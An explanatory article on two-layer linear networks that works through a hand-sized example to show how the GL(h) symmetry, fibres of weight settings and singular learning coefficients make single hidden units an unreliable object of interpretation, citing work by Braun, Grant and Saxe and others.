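# Hidden units, the GL symmetry and manifolds of critical points in two-layer networks

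## What is a two-layer linear network, and what is a hidden unit in it?

A two-layer linear network is a neural network that multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W1 and then by a matrix W2, returning W2 W1 x. The entries of the two matrices are the network's weights, and training means adjusting them until the outputs match a set of examples. A linear network applies no nonlinear function between the two multiplications, whereas networks in practical use pass every intermediate number through one, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

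If the network has n inputs, h intermediate values and m outputs, then W1 has size h by n and W2 has size m by h. The h numbers in the vector W1 x form the hidden layer, called "hidden" because the training examples fix only the inputs and the outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, call this vector the hidden-layer representation of x. Its i-th coordinate is the value of hidden unit i, also called a neuron. The unit consists of row i of W1, which holds the weights it uses to add up the inputs, and column i of W2, which holds the weights with which its value enters the outputs.

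The output depends on the weights only through the product M = W2 W1, the end-to-end matrix. Matrix multiplication lets one write M as a sum with one term per unit:

M = (column 1 of W2)(row 1 of W1) + … + (column h of W2)(row h of W1)

Each term is an outer product, a column times a row, which gives an m by n matrix. Its entry for output j and input k is the weight from unit i to output j times the weight from input k to unit i. All the rows of this matrix are multiples of a single row, so it has rank one, and M therefore has rank at most h.

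This formula leads people to ask what each unit does, because unit i has its own term, which one could delete to see what is lost. Nonlinear networks have a sum of the same form, and researchers read it unit by unit. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU units learns to imitate a network of three. They plot the path of every unit's input weights during training. In one of two training regimes, the paths cluster around the directions of the three units being imitated, so the question of what a single unit does has a sensible answer in that regime.

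In a linear network, M does not determine the hidden units, because one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers and change every unit without changing M. These matrices form the group GL(h). The full group is a symmetry only if the hidden layer is linear; nonlinear units keep only part of it, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

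### An example small enough to do by hand

The example network has two inputs, two outputs and the target matrix T = diag(3, 1), so the first output should be three times the first input and the second output should equal the second input. It has two hidden units, or three where a spare unit affects the result.

Training minimises the squared error, which is half the squared length of y − W2 W1 x, averaged over the examples (x, y). Assume that the inputs are whitened: the average of x x^T is the identity matrix, so each input has mean square one and no two inputs correlate. If y = T x, the error on one example is (T − M) x, and for whitened inputs the average squared length of that vector is just the sum of the squared entries of T − M. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and the loss becomes

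L = ½ ‖T − M‖² = ½ [ (3 − M11)² + M12² + M21² + (1 − M22)² ]

Uncorrelated noise in the examples' outputs would add a constant and nothing else.

A diagonal target is less special than it looks. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum

T = s1 u1 v1^T + s2 u2 v2^T + …

The v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the strengths s are nonnegative. Each term is a mode, in which the target maps the input direction v to the output direction u, scaled by s. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, rotate the input axes onto the v's and the output axes onto the u's, which makes the target diagonal. Rotations preserve lengths, so the loss keeps its form, and they don't involve the hidden layer. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient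 Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, also work with a diagonal matrix of singular values.

In the example, the modes lie along the axes. One maps the first input to the first output with strength 3, and the other maps the second input to the second output with strength 1. Because the two strengths differ, the decomposition is unique, apart from flipping the signs of a mode's u and v together. In these coordinates, the entry of W1 in row i and column k is the weight from input mode k to hidden unit i. Saxe and colleagues also read W1 this way.

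The reference solution is W1 = W2 = diag(√3, 1). Its product is diag(3, 1), so the loss is zero. Unit 1 contributes the outer product with a 3 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and unit 2 contributes the one with a 1 in the bottom right corner. The sum over units therefore matches the sum over modes term by term, with unit 1 producing the mode of strength 3 and unit 2 the mode of strength 1. A trained network might not have this structure.

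With two hidden units, the network has eight weights, while M has four entries. A third unit raises the number of weights to twelve but doesn't let the network compute anything new, since two units are enough for any 2 by 2 matrix. Setting the third unit's incoming and outgoing weights to zero extends the reference solution to width 3.

### Gradients, critical points and saddles

Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To find it, let E = T − M be the error that remains, so that L is half the sum of the squared entries of E. A small change dW1 in the first layer changes E by −W2 dW1. The loss then changes by the sum, over all entries, of E times this change, which equals minus the sum of the entries of W2^T E times those of dW1. The same argument works for the second layer, and the two gradients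 are

gradient for W1: −W2^T E

gradient for W2: −E W1^T

In the limit of very small steps gradient descent becomes a differential equation, gradient flow:

dW1/dt = W2^T E,  dW2/dt = E W1^T

Each layer's rate of change has the other layer and E as factors, and E contains the product of both layers. The equations are therefore cubic in the weights, although the network is linear in x.

For a single hidden unit i, row i of W1 moves at the rate (column i of W2)^T E, and column i of W2 moves at the rate E (row i of W1)^T. Other units affect these rates only through E. A unit whose weights are all zero never moves, so the spare unit in the width-3 example stays at zero throughout training.

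A critical point is a setting of the weights at which both gradients vanish. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no setting has a lower loss. It is a saddle if some nearby settings have a lower loss and others a higher one. The usual tool for telling these apart is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues measure how the loss curves in different directions. A saddle is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there, which means that the loss curves downward in some direction.

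Setting all eight weights of the example to zero gives a critical point, because the gradient for each layer has the other layer as a factor. The loss there is ½(9 + 1) = 5. Near this point, the loss is 5 − 3 M11 − M22 plus fourth-order terms in the weights. M11 and M22 are each a sum of two products ab of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. Each term −3ab contributes the eigenvalues 3 and −3 to the Hessian, and each term −ab contributes 1 and −1. The eight eigenvalues are therefore 3, 3, 1, 1, −1, −1, −3, −3, and the origin is a strict saddle. Near the origin, the loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

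The Hessian does not always determine whether a critical point is a minimum. Wendin and Altafini give the example of x⁴/4, which has its minimum at x = 0, where its second derivative is also zero.

### Why study a network that can only compute linear maps?

Linear networks are interesting because of how they train. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, give the two standard reasons for finding linear units dull: they compute only linear functions, and multiplying the layers together always gives a network with no hidden layer that computes the same function. Both reasons are true, but they concern what the network can compute rather than how it trains.

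The loss is a convex function of M, with its minimum at T, but it is not a convex function of the weights. If it were, the loss halfway between any two settings of the weights would be no higher than the average of the losses at those settings. The reference solution has loss zero, and so does its negative, W1 = W2 = −diag(√3, 1), because the minus signs cancel in the product. The point halfway between them is the origin, where the loss is 5. The loss is non-convex only because two unknown matrices are multiplied together. Baldi and Hornik show that it is convex in either layer when the other is held fixed.

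When they wrote, many people believed from simulations that gradient descent seldom got stuck in bad local minima, but nobody had an analytical result to support this. They proved that in the linear case, with a hidden layer no wider than the input and under mild conditions on the data, the loss has one minimum, up to inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers. Every other critical point is a saddle. Braun and colleagues cite a later theorem that rules out suboptimal local minima for any convex, differentiable loss if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output. They note that the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a minimum.

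The saddles leave their mark on the learning curve. Start the example with both layers at 0.001 times the identity matrix. Everything then stays diagonal, and each diagonal entry u of M, which is the strength that one mode has reached so far, obeys its own equation du/dt = 2u(s − u), where s is the strength in the target. Saxe and colleagues solve it:

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u0)

With u0 = 0.000001, the starting value here, the formula gives these numbers:

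| Time | Mode of strength 3 | Mode of strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.98 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.00 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss barely changes for the first 1.5 units of time, drops by nearly 4.5 over about the next 1.5, and barely changes again from time 3 to 5. During this second plateau, the weights are close to another saddle, W1 = W2 = diag(√3, 0), where E = diag(0, 1), both gradients vanish, and the loss is ½. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the same pattern, known as the saddle-to-saddle regime, in which the weights stay near one saddle, escape, and slow down near the next. The network learns the stronger mode first because the time a mode takes is inversely proportional to its strength, up to a logarithmic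 factor.

This loss curve is hard to distinguish from that of a nonlinear network, but every number in it has a formula. This is the main reason to study linear networks. Simon and colleagues note that the two kinds of network also share a strong dependence of the outcome on the initial weights. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritize the layered structure over the nonlinear activations until they have fully explored its limits, because the layers alone may produce much of what looks mysterious in deep learning. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* provides some support for this, with a single account of step-by-step learning for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. It measures the simplicity of a solution by how few hidden units it needs.

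The formulas rely on assumptions about the data and on carefully chosen starting weights, like the diagonal start above. Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks from small random weights, where the modes interfere with each other, and found that the analytical curves were still a reasonable approximation. They trained a network with tanh units, a smooth nonlinearity, on the same task, which had 32 mutually orthogonal input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The tanh network's modes rose in much the same way. But this was a single task with very orderly data, and they warn that the agreement probably depends on the problem.

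## Which changes to the hidden layer leave the function unchanged?

Take any invertible h by h matrix G, multiply W1 by G from the left, and multiply W2 by the inverse of G from the right. The new network returns

(W2 G^-1)(G W1) x = W2 (G^-1 G) W1 x = W2 W1 x

for every input x, which is what the old network returned. That line is the whole proof. Networks in practice usually also add a constant vector, a bias, after each multiplication, and so compute W2 (W1 x + b1) + b2. As Zhao and colleagues show, the argument still works if G multiplies the hidden bias as well:

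W2 G^-1 (G W1 x + G b1) + b2 = W2 (W1 x + b1) + b2

In both versions the vector of hidden values changes from z to G z, and the factor G^-1 in the second layer turns it back into z.

The invertible matrices form a group, GL(h). The group contains a transformation that does nothing, the result of applying any two members in succession is also a member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The way a longer succession is grouped must not matter either, which is always true for matrices. The three rotations and three reflections that put an equilateral triangle back onto itself form a smaller group, with six members, while GL(h) has infinitely many.

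A group acts on a space if each member moves the points of the space so that the identity leaves every point where it is, and applying G and then G' has the same effect as applying the product G'G. Here the points are weight settings. The second condition holds because (G'G)^-1 equals G^-1 G'^-1, so W2 is multiplied by the same matrix either way. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that can be reached from it by applying some G.

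Row reduction, the standard method for solving linear equations, breaks every invertible matrix into three kinds of step, and each has a meaning for hidden units:

- Swap two units, along with all their weights.
- Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a nonzero number c and divide its outgoing weights by c.
- Add c times the incoming weights of unit j to those of unit i, and subtract c times the outgoing weights of unit i from those of unit j.

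After a swap or a rescaling, one can still recognise the old units. The third kind of step, a shear, mixes them. Take G = [1 1; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and apply it to the reference solution W1 = W2 = diag(√3, 1). The weights become

W1 = [√3 1; 0 1],  W2 = [√3 −√3; 0 1]

Their product M is still diag(3, 1), but the terms of the two units have changed. Unit 1 now contributes [3 √3; 0 0] and unit 2 contributes [0 −√3; 0 1], and the off-diagonal entries cancel in the sum. Replacing the 1 in the corner of G with any number c changes these entries to c√3 and −c√3, so they can be arbitrarily large while the loss stays at zero.

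### How large is an orbit?

GL(h) has h² dimensions because an invertible matrix stays invertible under any small enough change to its h² entries. An orbit can have fewer dimensions, since different matrices G may produce the same weights. To count the lost dimensions, we find the matrices G that leave the weights unchanged and write them as G = I + N.

The condition G W1 = W1 then becomes N W1 = 0, so N must send every vector in the image of W1 (the set of hidden vectors that W1 can produce) to zero. The condition W2 G^-1 = W2 is equivalent to W2 G = W2, which becomes W2 N = 0. The image of N must therefore lie in the kernel of W2, the set of hidden vectors that W2 sends to zero.

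Let r1 and r2 be the ranks of W1 and W2. The image of W1 has dimension r1, which leaves h − r1 independent hidden directions on which N is still free. N can send each of these to any vector in the kernel of W2, which has dimension h − r2. The matrices that change nothing therefore form a set of dimension (h − r1)(h − r2), and

dimension of the orbit = h² − (h − r1)(h − r2)

For the reference solution at width 2, both ranks are 2 and the orbit has dimension 4. This accounts for all the available freedom, since the network has eight weights and the requirement M = diag(3, 1) imposes four equations. At width 3, with a spare unit whose weights are all zero, the ranks are still 2. GL(3) has dimension 9, but rescaling the spare unit doesn't change its zero weights, so the orbit has dimension 9 − 1 = 8. This again equals the number of weights, twelve, minus the four equations.

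The same pattern holds in wider networks. When both ranks are 2, the formula gives an orbit of dimension h² − (h − 2)² = 4h − 4, so each additional hidden unit adds four dimensions to the orbit, as many as the weights it adds.

The two saddles from the learning curve have smaller orbits. At the second plateau, where W1 = W2 = diag(√3, 0), both ranks are 1 and the orbit has dimension 3. At the origin, both ranks are 0, so the formula gives 4 − 4 = 0 and the orbit is a single point.

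### Settings that compute the same function but share no orbit

The fibre of M is the set of all weight settings whose product is M. Each orbit lies inside one fibre, but a fibre can contain many orbits. For example, the fibre of the zero map contains the origin, where both layers are zero, and every G leaves the origin unchanged. The same fibre also contains every setting where W1 is zero and W2 is nonzero, and no G takes the origin to any of these.

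Every invertible G preserves the kernel of W1 and the image of W2. The kernel of W1 is the set of inputs that produce only zeros in the hidden layer. Because G is invertible, G W1 v is zero exactly when W1 v is zero. The image of W2 is the set of outputs that the second layer can produce. Replacing W2 with W2 G^-1 only changes which hidden vectors produce which outputs.

Together with M, these two sets determine which orbit a weight setting belongs to. Suppose that (W1, W2) and (W1', W2') have the same product, the same kernel of the first layer and the same image of the second. Let G send W1 x to W1' x for every x. This is well defined because the kernels agree, and it is compatible with the second layer because both networks map x to M x. G must send each remaining hidden direction z to some z' with W2' z' = W2 z, which exists because the images agree. A dimension count shows that these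 vectors can be chosen to make G invertible.

The number of orbits in a fibre therefore depends on the choices M allows for the kernel of W1 and the image of W2. The kernel of W1 must lie inside the kernel of M, and the image of W2 must contain the image of M. If M is square and invertible, like the target diag(3, 1), its kernel is zero and its image is the whole output space, so there is one orbit at any width. There is also one orbit if M has rank h, because both layers then have rank h too, and the kernel of W1 and the image of W2 must equal those of M. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) proves this second case and extends it to deeper networks. In every other case the fibre contains several orbits.

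Braun and colleagues similarly conclude that, because G preserves the ranks of both layers, invertible maps describe all the solutions only if the input and output have the same size and the task has full rank. They add that real tasks may not meet these conditions. Invertible maps also describe all the solutions when M has rank h, an exception to this claim. Their paper gives a full parametrisation, with extra terms for the solutions that G cannot reach.

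Suppose that a network has 1,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, and that M has rank 10. The hidden layer needs to carry ten input directions, but it can carry up to 90 more, as long as the second layer discards them. Two networks can therefore compute the same function while carrying different numbers of directions, and no G turns one into the other. The problem extends beyond linear networks. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) write in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that the known symmetries often cannot account for all the weight changes that preserve the loss.

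For the width-2 example, the table lists all the kinds of orbit in the fibre of a matrix M, for each rank of M.

| Rank of M | Rank of W1 | Rank of W2 | Dimension of each orbit | Orbits of this kind | Dimension of all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | one | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | one | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | one | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | one | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | one | 0 |
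| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | one for each line | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | one for each line | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | one | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | one | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | one for each pair of lines | 5 |

The second plateau, with M = diag(3, 0), belongs to the smallest of the three orbits in its fibre. In the other two, one layer has rank 2 and the other layer leaves the extra direction unused. All points in the fibre have the same loss, but not all of them are critical.

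The fibre over the zero map contains infinitely many orbits, because when W1 has rank 1, its kernel is a line in the input plane, and different lines give different orbits. The last row describes the largest part of the fibre, where W1 has rank 1 and the kernel of W2 is exactly the image of W1.

*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) uses a larger group, which also changes the axes of the input and output spaces. Under this group, lines in different directions count as the same, and the number of orbits is finite for a linear network of any depth. The paper lists six orbits for a network whose three widths are all 2, and these are the six rows with M = 0.

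### One piece or two?

Trager and colleagues show when the weights of a linear network of any depth can be changed continuously from one solution to another without changing the function on the way. For two layers, the fibre of M has exactly two connected pieces if M has rank h, which is possible only when the hidden layer is no wider than the input or the output. Otherwise the fibre is a single piece.

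If M has rank h, the fibre is a copy of GL(h), since each G gives a different weight setting and every setting in the fibre comes from some G. The fibre therefore has two pieces, one where G has positive determinant and one where it has negative determinant. A continuous path between them would have to pass through determinant zero, where G is not invertible.

In the example at width 2, the sign of det W1 shows which piece a solution is in. The reference solution has det W1 = √3. Swapping its two hidden units gives

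W1 = [0 1; √3 0],  W2 = [0 √3; 1 0]

with det W1 = −√3. This is the same network with its units listed in a different order, but any continuous path from one to the other must leave the set of perfect solutions. The negative of the reference solution also has det W1 = √3, so it lies in the same piece as the reference solution. The straight line between those two passes through the saddle at the origin, but there is also a path with zero loss: let G be a rotation of the hidden layer and increase its angle from 0 to 180 degrees.

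At width 3 the swap becomes possible too. The matrix diag(1, 1, −1) flips the sign of the spare unit, which has no effect because its weights are zero, and its determinant is −1. Combining this flip with a swap of the first two units gives a matrix with determinant +1. This matrix rotates the hidden layer by 180 degrees about the axis halfway between those of units 1 and 2, and one can carry out the rotation gradually. After 90 degrees, units 1 and 2 both have incoming weights of about (0.87, 0.5), and the spare unit has (−1.22, 0.71). Each unit's outgoing weights still equal its incoming weights, and the product is still diag(3, 1). After 180 degrees, the spare unit is back at zero and the other two have changed places.

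A spare unit isn't necessary if M has rank below h. For M = 0, shrinking both layers to zero together keeps their product at zero, so every setting in the fibre has a path to the origin. For other matrices of rank below h, Trager and colleagues construct the paths explicitly.

They also prove a stronger result for networks in which every hidden layer is wider than the input or wider than the output. Given any continuous path from one function to another, and any weights for its two ends, the weights can follow that path if they can first move within the starting fibre and finally within the last one. In deep linear networks, for a matrix M of the highest rank that the network can compute, the number of pieces doubles with every hidden layer whose width equals that rank.

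### What is the right number of parameters?

Many changes to the weights stay within a fibre or can be offset by changes that do. This matters in statistics, where the usual way to compare models is to penalise each for its number of parameters.

The Bayesian version starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and averages the probability of the data over it. The negative logarithm of this average is a score for the model, and lower is better. For an ordinary model with d parameters and N examples, the score contains a penalty of (d/2) log N, because only weights within about 1/√N of the best setting fit the data well enough to matter, and a ball of that radius takes up a share of the space proportional to N^(−d/2). If the best settings form a surface, the weights that matter form a thin layer around it. As N grows, this layer gets thinner but no shorter along the surface,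 so the penalty is smaller.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, replaces d/2 with a number λ called the learning coefficient. The penalty becomes λ log N, up to a correction in log log N. Aoyagi (2025) derives this expansion in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*.

Statisticians know the two-layer linear network with Gaussian noise in its outputs as reduced-rank regression. According to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), Aoyagi and Watanabe found its learning coefficient in 2005 for every combination of the three widths and the rank r of the true map. Aoyagi gives the formula for linear networks of any depth. It is complicated in general, but if at least one of the widths equals r, it reduces to

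λ = r (n + m − r) / 2

For the target diag(3, 1) this is 2 · (2 + 2 − 2) / 2 = 2, at both width 2 and width 3. Counting all the weights, eight at width 2 and twelve at width 3, would have given 4 and 6. With 1,000 examples, log N is about 6.9, so the true penalty is about 13.8 at both widths, and the spare unit adds nothing to it, at least to this order. Counting weights would give penalties of 27.6 and 41.4, which would wrongly make the wider model look much worse.

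Aoyagi finds that biases add m/2 to λ, whatever the widths of the hidden layers. Each of the m output biases therefore adds 1/2, as an ordinary parameter would, and the hidden biases add nothing. This is because b1 affects the output only through W2 b1 + b2, so a change in b2 can always cancel the effect of a change in b1.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi began their work in order to understand Aoyagi's formula, and they found a much simpler way to state it:

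λ = ½ (number of weights − dimension of the fibre)

For singular models in general, the right-hand side is only an upper bound. For example, the function x⁴ is zero at a single point on the line, so the bound is ½, but its learning coefficient is ¼. This is because x⁴ is flatter than x² near zero, so more of the line is nearly optimal. In linear networks, the loss is never flat enough for the formula to fail, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call these networks "mildly singular".

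This version gives the coefficients directly from the table of orbits. At width 2, targets of rank 1 and rank 2 both have a fibre of dimension 4, so λ = (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If the true map is zero, the settings in which both layers have rank 1 raise the fibre's dimension to 5, which lowers λ to 3/2. From width 3 on, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 2 for every 2 by 2 target, which is half the number of entries in M.

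The formula assumes that the network can represent the true map exactly, and it describes an average over all weights in the limit of many examples. Gradient descent instead follows a single path from a particular starting point, and the calculation does not imply that it visits the parts of a fibre in proportion to their volume. λ is also a property of the whole fibre, determined by the fibre's largest part. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect the same rule to hold around each point of the fibre, with the local dimension in place of the overall one, but leave the proof to later work.

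## Why is a single hidden unit a misleading thing to study?

All the weight settings on one orbit compute the same function, so a quantity computed from the weights describes that function only if it has the same value at every point of the orbit. This condition is not sufficient if the fibre contains several orbits. For example, the rank of W1 is constant along each orbit but can differ between orbits in the same fibre.

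People who study a hidden unit usually look at four things, all of which fail the criterion: the weights on its inputs, its activation (its value on a given input), its selectivity (how much more strongly it responds to some inputs than to others), and the rise in the loss when they delete it.

In the width-2 example, W1 is invertible at every solution, so G W1 can be made equal to any invertible matrix A by setting G = A W1^-1. Unit 1 can therefore have any nonzero input weights in a perfect network, provided that W2 changes to match. Its activation on a given input can also take any value if the hidden vector for that input is nonzero, because a suitable G can map that vector to any other nonzero vector.

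Swapping or rescaling hidden units preserves their selectivity, but a shear can destroy it. At the reference solution, unit 1 responds only to the first input and unit 2 only to the second, so both look perfectly selective. After the shear G = [1 1; 0 1], unit 1 has input weights (√3, 1) and responds to both inputs. If the upper-right entry of G is 10 instead of 1, the weights are (√3, 10), and unit 1 responds almost six times as strongly to the second input as to the first. All three networks give identical outputs on every input, but someone recording from unit 1 would describe it differently in each.

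### What happens when one deletes a unit

Deletion looks like a more serious test, because it intervenes in the network and measures the effect on the loss. To delete unit i, one sets its weights to zero, which removes its term from the sum for M. If the loss was zero before, the missing term is the whole error, and therefore

loss after deleting unit i = ½ · (squared length of its input weights) · (squared length of its output weights)

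At the reference solution, this is ½ · 3 · 3 = 4.5 for unit 1 and ½ · 1 · 1 = 0.5 for unit 2. It would be natural to conclude that unit 1 matters nine times as much. Here is the same calculation at two other points of the orbit:

| Weights | Loss without unit 1 | Loss without unit 2 | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| After the shear G = [1 1; 0 1] | 6 | 2 | 5 |
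| After a 45-degree rotation | 2 | 2 | 5 |

After the rotation, the two units matter equally. After the shear, deleting unit 1 does more damage than deleting both units. Without unit 1 to cancel it, the off-diagonal −√3 from unit 2 reaches the output. The 6 therefore includes an error that unit 2 introduces.

If the corner entry of the shear is a number c, the two losses become 4.5 + 1.5c² and 0.5 + 1.5c², so both can be arbitrarily large. Neither can fall below 0.5, because a network with one remaining unit can compute only matrices of rank one, and the best of these, diag(3, 0), has loss 0.5. Over the whole orbit, the loss after deleting unit 1 takes every value from 0.5 upwards. The function the network computes determines this lower limit, but the loss for a particular network also depends on which weights it uses to compute that function.

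Studying a single unit is even more misleading when the network has a spare one. At width 3, the reference solution has deletion losses of 4.5, 0.5 and 0, so the third unit seems to do nothing. Halfway through the rotation that exchanges units 1 and 2, the outputs are unchanged but the losses are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so the third unit now seems the most important.

### An elephant in the hidden layer

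Single units depend on the choice of axes, but one might hope that the hidden layer as a whole still reflects the task. Braun and colleagues worked out how far this is true for two-layer linear networks. They allow training data that do not cover all input directions, and they distinguish four classes of solution:

- General linear solutions are all the weight settings that minimise the training error.
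- Least-squares solutions are those whose end-to-end matrix M has the smallest Frobenius norm. M then sends every input direction that the data never use to zero.
- Minimum representation-norm solutions have the smallest sum of squared hidden activations on the training data plus squared output weights.
- Minimum weight-norm solutions have the smallest sum of squared weights in the two layers.

The first class contains the other three, and the second contains the fourth. The third doesn't have to lie inside the second, because it leaves the first layer free in input directions where the data have no component. For whitened inputs, the third and fourth classes coincide.

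In the running example, the inputs are whitened and cover the whole plane, so only two distinct classes of solution remain. The general and least-squares solutions are the same set, the entire fibre. The minimum-norm solutions are the reference solution and its rotations and reflections. The squared weights of each minimum-norm solution sum to 8, while those of the sheared network sum to 12.

Braun and colleagues compare hidden layers using the representational similarity matrix. Its entries are dot products of the hidden vectors for pairs of inputs, so it shows which inputs the network represents as similar. For general and least-squares solutions, this matrix depends on the particular solution, and they call such representations task-agnostic. They call the representations task-specific for both kinds of minimum-norm solution, where the training data completely determine the matrix.

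They demonstrate the difference on 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. Each item's input is a random vector of 16 numbers, and its output is 31 features that give its place in the hierarchy, such as whether it is alive or a plant. The network has 16 hidden units. They found weights that solve the task and also make the hidden activations form a picture of an elephant when displayed as an image. This network's similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy.

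Sixteen random vectors of length 16 are linearly independent, so W1 can map them to any 16 hidden vectors. If those hidden vectors are also linearly independent, W2 can map them to any outputs.

In the minimum-norm solutions, by contrast, the activations look like noise, but the similarity matrix of the hidden vectors shows the hierarchy. For the minimum representation-norm solutions, Braun and colleagues' formula for this matrix amounts to the matrix square root of the similarity matrix of the network's outputs, so items with similar outputs have similar hidden vectors. For the minimum weight-norm solutions, the matrix also depends on the similarities between the inputs.

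Even these solutions don't determine the units. If T = U S V^T is the singular value decomposition of the target, the minimum weight-norm solutions are

W1 = R √S V^T,  W2 = U √S R^T

where R is any matrix with perpendicular columns of length one. In the example at width 2, R is a rotation or a reflection. If it rotates the hidden layer by an angle θ, the input weights of unit 1 become (√3 cos θ, −sin θ), and deleting the unit raises the loss to ½(1 + 2cos²θ)². This can be anything from 0.5 to 4.5. Meanwhile, the hidden vectors for the first and second inputs stay perpendicular at every θ, with squared lengths 3 and 1. After the shear, they meet at 45 degrees. Restricting attention to minimum-norm solutions therefore gives meaning to the similarities between inputs, but not to single units.

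### Which demands on a network restrict its hidden layer?

Trained networks, and perhaps brains, often have hidden representations that reflect the task. Such representations may have advantages, and Braun and colleagues test three possible ones.

One criterion is better generalisation. They look for the solutions of a first task that have the lowest error on a second dataset, and find that this restricts only what M does to input directions absent from the first task. The hidden activity on the training data can still be anything that solves the task, because the error on any dataset depends on the weights only through M and so is the same everywhere on the orbit.

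Robustness to input noise also depends only on M. If independent noise with variance σ² enters at each input, the expected loss rises by ½σ²‖M‖². In the example, the rise is 5σ² for every solution in the fibre. Robustness to input noise favours least-squares solutions, but these include task-agnostic ones, such as elephants.

Noise in the weights, by contrast, raises the expected loss by an amount that changes along the orbit, because larger weights in one layer amplify the noise in the other. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, the increase depends on the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights, which only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. In the example, if every weight receives independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, the expected loss rises from zero to about 0.080 at the reference solution and all its rotations, but to about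 0.120 after the shear.

Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure towards robust or small weights may explain why different systems arrive at similar representations. They call this an inductive bias (a tendency to prefer some solutions over others), not a general principle, so inferring shared function from shared representation requires a separate argument. When noise enters both the inputs and the weights, their exact result identifies the best class only for whitened inputs, because otherwise the answer depends on the statistics of the data.

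They then repeated the exercise with ReLU networks of 1,024 hidden units, trained from small initial weights to classify MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. An optimisation procedure rearranged the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label of every training image stayed the same. Preserving the labels is a weaker condition than preserving the function, because the outputs may change as long as the same output stays the largest for each image.

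A second experiment used changes that preserve the outputs exactly:

- rescaling units;
- adding units with random input weights and zero output weights;
- duplicating units and halving their output weights;
- changing input weights only in directions that never occur in the training data.

The last of these preserves the outputs on the training data, and the others preserve them on all inputs. Such changes were enough to produce a task-agnostic similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues also measured the test error of networks from eight random starts. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the error. Under input noise, only the networks with altered weights in unused input directions did worse. Under weight noise, the rescaled and enlarged networks got worse faster than the originals, though duplicated units helped a little by averaging out the noise. The pattern matches the linear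 theory, but the experiment covered only selected transformations of one kind of network on one easy task, and nobody has a full description of the solutions of a general nonlinear network to compare them with.

### Random walks and representational drift

The hidden layer's freedom affects the methods that neuroscientists and machine learning researchers use to compare networks. To see how, Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the solutions of a small regression task with six inputs, 16 hidden units, two outputs and four training examples. In the least-squares class, each step perturbed the weights and then restored a solution by gradient descent and a correction. In the minimum-norm classes, they varied the rotation R and any other weights each class leaves free.

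They first tested linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression on one network's hidden activity predicts another's. Researchers often take a high score as evidence that two systems process information similarly. In the simulation, pairs of networks with the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions. The class of solution mattered much more. Task-agnostic networks predicted almost all networks well, while task-specific networks predicted task-agnostic ones badly, even when both computed the same function.

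Rank explains these results. Hidden activity in a task-specific network has only as many independent directions as the task requires, which is two here, and no linear map can turn two directions into four. A task-agnostic network usually has four independent directions on four examples, and a regression on those can fit any four values. A larger dataset would weaken this effect, so the exact scores are a poor guide to experiments with thousands of stimuli.

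Representational similarity analysis, which correlates the similarity (or distance) matrices of two systems, did better between task-specific networks, where the correlation stayed constant throughout the walk. It was still imperfect between networks from the two minimum-norm classes, even when they computed the same function, because their similarity matrices differ. When either network was task-agnostic, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably.

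In the third test, Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to the hidden activity at the start of a walk and kept it fixed while the weights changed. The decoder's error soon grew, although the network's outputs stayed correct because its second layer had changed along with the first. Rotating the hidden layer is enough to cause this.

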